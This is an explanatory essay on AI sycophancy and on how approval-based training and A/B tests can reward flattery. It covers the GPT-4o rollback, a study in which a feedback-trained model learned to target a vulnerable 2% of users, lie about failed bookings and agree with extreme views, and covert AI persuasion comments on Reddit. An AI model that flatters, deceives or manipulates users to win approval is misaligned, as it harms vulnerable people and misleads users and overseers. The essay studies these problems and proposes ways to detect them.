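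The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel about sycophancy in HH, which they thought was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Both accounts could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing. But if the newspaper is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

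On either account, OpenAI used thumbs ratings to help train the model, then used users' reactions in the A/B test to help decide whether to release it. The test was a poor check on the training, because a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to win it again.

This reliance on users' preferences began before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data hardly improved on tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models. According to people who worked on the model, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make it unsafe.

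The gap between the science tests and LM Arena doesn't prove flattery. People may have liked clearer or warmer writing, which a science test wouldn't measure, but a model that had learned only to flatter could have produced the same gap.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. Most of these changes add evidence other than users' approval.

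OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with flattery that they come to want, for the same reason that Bob's final standards couldn't protect him from the conspiracy feed.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to seek approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December the chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal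 that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from becoming too powerful.

### Training models to please simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied the effect of such ratings in a controlled experiment (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Micah Carroll, one of the paper's two lead authors, also worked on the paper about Bob and Diana.

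They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose makers had trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down, collected new conversations with the changed model, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

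| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Supporting the wish | Encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then had a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
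| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreeing | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well in almost all of these situations before the training, but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Because real users would not all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into a susceptible group, who rewarded such encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their drug use, while giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

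Without anyone designing it to, the model singled out the vulnerable 2% of users for encouragement and advised the other 98% properly, because this won approval from both groups. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98%, and advising everyone properly would have lost the approval of the 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but no version of this filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model became more likely to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

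Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the model still encouraged users in the therapy setting to harm themselves or others.

The experiment has serious limits. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, and they admit that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would rate answers this way. The main model was small, although the problem also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the main model. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment couldn't test whether a year of flattery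 changes a user's standards.

Later work with newer models found a similar but much weaker effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They checked each model for five kinds of harmful content, and nine of the ten rates rose. Qwen's rate of false information in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was false information in Llama's social media posts, which became less common.

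El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So training on simulated approval did make the pitches more appealing to people. But the rate of misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain this preference, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better writing.

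Both experiments used small models by current standards. Meta's experiment used a larger model and real users. Its results were milder than the deception Williams and colleagues found, though Meta's researchers also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

### What an average leaves out

A company that releases the version with the highest average rating can harm a small group of users without noticing. Suppose 80% of users approve of the current version. A new version has a slightly pleasanter manner, and 81% of ordinary users approve of it. But it also encourages 2% of users to do something dangerous, and 95% of those users approve, because it told them what they wanted to hear. The average is

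(98% × 81%) + (2% × 95%) ≈ 81.3%

so the company sees an improvement of 1.3 points and releases the new version. With 800 million users, it would be endangering 16 million people.

The harmed users raise the average slightly here, but they would be hard to detect in it even if they objected. If all of them disapproved, the average would be 79.4%, only 0.6 points lower than before. The company could more than offset that drop by raising approval among the other users slightly, to 82%.

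The groups that matter may be much smaller than 2%. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the first group at 560,000 people. That group includes people whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms, and OpenAI says the chatbot's causal role is unsettled.

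The invented A/B test at the start, with 10,000 people in each group, would include about seven such people per group. If all seven in the group using the new version left because it made them worse, retention would fall by 0.07 percentage points, a tenth of the standard error. If they came back every day because it confirmed their delusions, their use would count in its favour.

The company could calculate separate averages for different groups, but only if it knew which users were susceptible. It could also try to learn each person's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues for doing so but also warns that a system that knows a person's biases and emotional weak points could use them to manipulate that person. The model in the therapy setting had already learned to treat each kind of user in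 the way that kind of user rewarded.

Using paid annotators avoids part of this problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It can get much more information from a user who tells it about her life.

### The complaints that worked

The April update is also the best evidence that users can detect a bad model. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but once everyone had it, OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. Within a weekend, users had exposed a problem that the company's own evaluations had missed. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports their complaints and Altman's promise of a fix by the Tuesday after the release.

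Users' complaints were more useful than thumbs ratings, partly because some users tested the model with questions whose honest answers they already knew, so they could tell that it was flattering them. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. Another, quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried, asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that he might be closer than he realised.

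They also posted the answers in public, where other people could compare them with their own. If the assistant tells Ruth that her lesson plan is brilliant, she can't tell from that answer whether the praise depends on the plan's quality. If she then reads its answer about the cereal cafe, she has good reason to think it would have praised any plan. A reporter for Fortune (2025) describes enjoying ChatGPT's praise for an outline until it became so extravagant that the reporter wondered whether the chatbot would ever call an idea second-rate. A thumbs up given before then would have recorded only that the reporter enjoyed the praise.

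But the complaints caught only the most blatant flattery. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which had been the default for about a month before HH replaced it. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. Most of the people who complained were not the ones at greatest risk, some of whom were returning to ChatGPT for many hours a day. And if a company began choosing the versions that drew the fewest complaints, complaints could lose their value too, since a model can avoid them by flattering people less obviously.

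Some of the most useful feedback that spring was praise. In March, weeks before the update, Altman and other OpenAI executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. With only a thumbs up, these people would have looked like some of the product's happiest users. Because they described their conversations, Altman could see that something might be wrong, and he asked his staff to look into it.

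## Which tests could separate endorsement from the effects of influence?

Few users tell a company's chief executive about their conversations, as the people who emailed Altman did. A company that has only Ruth's ratings and her answer to the December survey needs another way to find out whether the assistant led her to approve of it. It could tell her what the assistant did and ask again, or wait to see whether her approval lasts. It could also ask new users what they want before they start, compare users with people who never used the assistant, or accept only changes that a user would favour by both her old and new standards.

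### Telling users what the AI did

The company could show Ruth a dozen of the assistant's comments on her lesson plans, explain that the assistant's training had rewarded agreement, and ask her again whether the assistant treated her well. This can correct a false belief about what the assistant did, but it may not correct her standard for good treatment if she learned that standard from the assistant.

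*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, a 2023 study of a writing assistant that shifted people's opinions, describes a follow-up message that explained the experiment and its results to participants. Of the participants, 1,469 completed the follow-up, in a median time of 109 seconds, and 839 left comments. The researchers wanted to inform people and hear their concerns, but they could also have used the message to repeat their original questions.

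### The AI comments on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes a member's mind, he can award it a "delta" to acknowledge this. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results:

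| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, members never raised a concern that AI had written the comments. The AI figures cover only 478 of 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out posts that members later deleted. The AI wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the one to publish. The draft predates the end of the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators later released.

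The forum's moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, and many people condemned it. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The people who condemned the experiment were not necessarily the ones who had awarded deltas, so their reaction doesn't show that approval collapsed once people knew what had happened. If the three AI groups were equal in size, members had awarded about 70 deltas to the replies in the draft's sample. In its announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) doesn't mention anyone asking those members whether they stood by their awards.

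It is also unclear which part of the experiment people minded. Members had invited others to change their minds, so they presumably didn't object to persuasion itself, though the moderators did accuse the researchers of "psychological manipulation". The moderators also objected to AI, calling the forum "a decidedly human space", but their rule is against undisclosed AI. Secrecy made the worst comments possible, in which AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, 43% of the comments claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience.

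One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the team gladly helps researchers who approach it first. The moderator objected that these researchers had not asked and that they were manipulating members instead of just observing them. Secrecy was probably the main grievance, but the statements don't show how much each objection mattered.

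The moderators also objected to using AI to guess members' personal details. Yet replies that used those guesses earned deltas about as often as replies that didn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People can therefore object to how an AI treated them even if that treatment had no measurable effect on their opinions.

Going back to the members who awarded deltas would have shown more than the public reaction did. The researchers could have asked them whether they still held their new opinions and, separately, whether they minded how those opinions had been changed. A man who changed his mind about teachers' pay because of an argument may find the argument just as good when he learns that an AI wrote it. If he changed his mind because of a survivor's account of her own assault, and the survivor was invented, he no longer has that reason for his new view. Comparing the answers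 of members persuaded by invented testimony with those of members persuaded by plain arguments would show how much the false identities mattered.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, separated objections to persuasion from objections to AI. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about being contacted by a political campaign, either to inform or to persuade them, and by either a human or a chatbot. People judged persuasion more harshly than information on five of six measures in the US and all six in the UK. They also judged AI more harshly than a human on five measures in each country.

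So making the AI comments public from the start might not have removed every objection. But the descriptions in this experiment were open about the AI and the aim of persuading, so the results don't show how much people mind secrecy. Testing that would require adding secret versions of all four descriptions. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) reports an exit poll in which participants mostly supported the use of AI in public debates if it was explicit and people knew how the system had been developed. They had not yet learned that the survey had used AI.

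### Koko's support messages

In October 2022, Koko, a service through which people give each other emotional support, let helpers use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to draft replies, which they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the trial covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Co-founder Rob Morris said in January 2023 that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone. But he added in the same thread, quoted in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then* (2023), that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

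Many readers took this to mean that users had liked the messages until they learned the truth. Morris then told Gizmodo that the "people" were himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

If users didn't know about the AI, their approval may have depended on ignorance. If they saw the note and still preferred these messages, disclosure did not stop them from approving. Gizmodo raises doubts about how well Koko informed its users, and *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that Morris had no official data to share. Without the ratings and a record of who had seen the note, the Koko case can't support either conclusion.

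### Knowing about flattery and being swayed by it

Even when disclosure lowers approval, it may not undo the influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI that took their side in a real quarrel. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the strongest warning, which added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

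The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. These are the effects of the other two, in standard deviations, compared with no label:

| What people were asked | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| How far they trusted the AI morally | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How likely they were to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
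| How far they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| How willing they were to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw a warning thought less of the AI, but it didn't clearly change their minds about the quarrel. They felt just as understood by the AI as people who saw no warning, and feeling understood may be how the flattery worked.

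The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings' estimated effect on how much people thought they had been in the right is nearly as large as their effect on how objective the AI seemed. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 standard deviations. Of the four results on influence in the table, only the last rules out a benefit of that size, so the warnings may have helped a little.

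The banners also warned about what the chatbot might do, whereas the disclosure test requires telling people what it did. Participants learned what it had done only after the last questionnaire, when the researchers explained that they had told the AI to take the user's side. Asking the questions again at that point would have completed the test.

A company that tells Ruth about the flattery should therefore ask what she now thinks of both the assistant and her lesson plans, because she could rate the assistant lower and still believe everything it told her. The wording of the explanation also matters, since "the assistant manipulated you" and "the assistant was encouraging" could describe the same conversations, and each would push her towards an answer. Showing her the conversations would help, as would giving the same explanation to people whose assistant had been frank.

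### Waiting to see whether approval lasts

A company could also measure approval over a longer period, which would catch influence that pleases people briefly but harms them later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Their model concerns how far ahead an AI's training makes it plan, but a company choosing between products faces much the same difficulty. A longer period makes influence more attractive because it allows kinds of influence that take many steps and gives influence more time to make up for its initial drawbacks. It also reveals harms that appear late, which makes some influence less attractive.

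Suppose, with invented figures, that users of a frank assistant give it 5 points a day. Users of a second assistant, which uses clickbait, give it 10 points on the first day and 1 a day after that, because they are disillusioned. A third assistant flatters its users, which mildly annoys them, and they give it 4 points a day for the first 30 days. By then the flattery has taught them to want agreement, and they give it 8 points a day from then on.

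| Total points after | Frank assistant | Clickbait | Slow flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 days | 50 | 19 | 40 |
| 90 days | 450 | 99 | 600 |

A company would choose the clickbait if it measured for one day, the frank assistant if it measured for ten days, and the assistant that had changed its users' standards if it measured for 90 days. No single period is reliable for every product, because influence can take effect within a day or take as long as a year.

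Waiting is more useful if users stop using the assistant in the meantime. If Ruth thinks less of it after three months away, her earlier approval may have depended on hearing from it every evening. Similarly, people put a lower price on Facebook after a month without it. But Ruth may instead have forgotten how useful the assistant was. And if a year of the assistant agreeing with her has permanently changed what she wants from an adviser, she will approve of it just as much after the break.

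### Asking beforehand

The company could ask new users what they would accept before the assistant has influenced them. It could show Ruth a frank comment and a flattering one on the same weak lesson plan, ask which she would want, and ask whether she would mind if the assistant softened its opinion without telling her. Concrete examples matter because nearly everyone will say they want honesty if asked in general terms.

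If she answers before her first conversation, the assistant can't have influenced her answer. That answer may still be a poor guide to what she would want after a month of using the assistant, and relying on it could hold her to standards she had good reason to outgrow. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants were also judging contact they had only read about. Some might have enjoyed a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, or found it worse than they expected.

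The r/changemyview experiment fails this test regardless of what happened to the deltas. The forum already prohibited undisclosed AI, and the moderators say they would have refused permission. The rule doesn't show what each member would have accepted, but it predated the AI's comments, so they couldn't have influenced it.

Asking people beforehand can spoil an experiment that depends on their not knowing what is being tested. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested a way around this, crediting the ethicist Sissela Bok. A government that can't publish its war plans for approval can still ask citizens whether it may keep such plans secret. Researchers could ask a forum whether they may post deceptively for a certain kind of research, without saying when. The reader expected most members to refuse. If they did, the researchers would learn something about endorsement before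 posting anything.

### Comparing users with people who never had the AI

Ruth's standards might have changed during the year for reasons unrelated to the assistant. For example, working under a harsh new head teacher could have led her to value kindness. To separate the assistant's effect from other causes, a company needs a holdout group of comparable people from whom it withholds the assistant.

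Carroll and colleagues define influence by the same comparison. In their model, an AI influences a person if her standards develop differently from how they would have developed without it. A company can't observe both versions of Ruth, but it can compare two large groups that it formed at random. Suppose 60% of each group wants a frank adviser in January. By December the share has fallen to 40% among users and 57% in the holdout group. The effect of the assistant is then

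(40% − 60%) − (57% − 60%) = −17 percentage points

A company that studied only its users would have estimated the change at 20 points, and it would have missed the change if it had measured only their satisfaction.

People in the holdout group can also read users' conversations and judge the assistant's conduct. If they approve, the company has approval from people whose standards the assistant didn't shape. But these judges have never used the assistant, so they can only guess at things a user may know from experience, such as whether gentle comments help her to work.

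The group also has to avoid similar products, which is difficult when assistants are so widespread. Zhao and colleagues took ChatGPT away from existing users for two weeks, which avoids having to find people who have never used it. But using ChatGPT may already have changed those users, so the company would learn what happens when they stop, not what they would have been like if they had never used it.

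A difference between the groups also doesn't show which group has the better standards. Friends, advertisements and social media feeds still influence people without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues consider having an AI serve the standards that people would have developed on their own, and point out that this gives up on helping them develop better ones. Under that rule, a tutor could give no weight to a love of mathematics that the pupil would never have acquired without him.

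### Requiring the old and new standards to agree

If neither Ruth's January standards nor her December standards can be trusted alone, a company could accept only conduct that both favour. The cautious compromise that Carroll and colleagues tried works this way, rejecting any plan that scores below doing nothing by any set of standards. Suppose having no assistant scores 0, and teaching Ruth to ask for sources scores +2 by her January standards and +8 by her December standards. The company would accept the lesson but reject flattery that scored −3 and +8, because the January score is below 0.

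The condition often permits nothing, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows. By his original standards, each exposure scores −100 and each step of being left alone scores +10. If the AI exposes him *k* times in *n* steps, the total by those standards is

−100*k* + 10(*n* − *k*) = 10*n* − 110*k*

Doing nothing scores 10*n*, so the AI passes only if *k* is zero. The altered Bob would much prefer to see the theories, but he can't overrule the veto.

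The rule covers standards a person could come to hold as well as those she does hold, so there may be very many vetoes. If each of 20 possible versions of Ruth had an independent 95% chance of preferring a plan to doing nothing, the chance that all of them would prefer it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The versions would not be fully independent, but each one the company considers can only make approval harder.

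A company could use a weaker test that checks only the standards Ruth held in January and those she holds in December. This would allow more influence, but it would still rule out most influence that people resist at first and are later glad of. Preferring the assistant to no assistant is also a weak requirement if she would have preferred a franker assistant to either. Carroll and colleagues address this by rejecting any plan if another acceptable plan does better by at least one standard and no worse by the others.

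### A study of an assistant that softens bad news

These tests would work better together, since each can make up for another's limitations. Suppose researchers recruit 2,400 adults preparing for a language exam and have them practise for 12 weeks with an assistant that comments on their essays and estimates their chance of passing. One version of the assistant is frank, while another softens bad news without telling users, by leaving out the most serious weakness and raising the estimate.

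Before anyone starts, each learner reads a frank and a softened comment on a weak essay. She says which she would want and whether she would mind not being told about the softening. She also says whether she would rather have the softened assistant or none. The researchers then assign 600 learners at random to each of four groups:

- a frank assistant;
- a softened assistant, without telling them;
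- a softened assistant, after telling them that it softens bad news;
- no assistant, only practice papers and model answers.

The learners would agree to the study knowing that the researchers will explain some features only at the end. Similarly, participants in the experiments described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Learners who know that something is being withheld may be more suspicious than ordinary users. The Zurich researchers gave people's awareness of being observed as a reason for running their experiment in public, but preventing that awareness here would mean deceiving people about an exam they care about.

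After 12 weeks the learners say whether the assistant treated them well, and choose again between the frank and softened comments. Examiners who don't know which group each learner was in then mark a sample of her essays and note what the assistant left out. The researchers show her these marks and notes alongside the assistant's comments and repeat the questions. They do the same for the frank group, in case people become more critical whenever they reread old comments. This happens before the real exam, so that nobody sits it with a false idea of her chances. The learners then lose access to the assistant, and the researchers question them again three months later.

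Two kinds of outside judge take part. The examiners establish what the assistant did, but they have no special authority over how gentle a learner should want the comments to be. Learners from the group without an assistant read some of the softened comments, with the same explanation, and say whether they would approve of them.

With 600 people in each group and approval near 60%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

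√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, so the study would usually detect a gap of 8 points or more. The researchers might see any of these patterns:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After the explanation, approval falls in the secretly softened group but not in the frank group | Users approved because they didn't know what the assistant had done |
| Approval falls in the secretly softened group but stays high among those who knew from the start | Users mind the secrecy more than the softening |
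| Approval survives the explanation, most users wanted softened comments at the start, and learners without an assistant approve too | Users endorse the softening |
| Approval survives the explanation, but most users wanted frank comments at the start, and learners without an assistant still do | Using the assistant changed what people want |
| Approval survives the explanation but fades within three months | It depended on continued use or on the pleasure of recent praise |

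The patterns can also occur together. Users might endorse the softening itself, for example, and still object that nobody told them about it.

A company could act on most of these results. If users minded only the secrecy, it could tell them that the assistant softens its comments. It could also offer softened comments only to learners who preferred that assistant to no assistant, both at the start and after the explanation, and who didn't prefer the frank one.

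The result in which the assistant changed what people want is the hardest to interpret. Suppose that after the explanation, 330 of the 600 people in the secretly softened group (55%) approve, compared with 35% of the learners without an assistant. At that lower rate, we would expect about 210 of the 600 to approve anyway. If the assistant turned nobody against softening, it accounts for the approval of about 120 of the 330, or 36%. The researchers couldn't identify those 120, so for any particular learner who approves, there is about a one in three chance that she wouldn't have approved without the assistant's influence.

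It also would not follow that the assistant had harmed those 120 people. They may have discovered that harsh comments make them give up. The researchers could check whether the softened group practised more and passed the exam as often as the frank group. If so, its members may have learned something true about themselves that the learners without an assistant had no chance to find out. If the softened group passed less often, that explanation would be much weaker.

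But some learners who said in January that they would rather know the truth might still prefer the softening after hearing that it had lowered their chance of passing, because they enjoyed the 12 weeks more. The researchers could read the conversations to see whether the assistant had given these learners reasons to change their minds or had just never let them get used to criticism. For those who had just got used to praise, the study would show how their preference arose and how much the softening had lowered their chance of passing. It would not settle whether a company should respect that preference or their original one.
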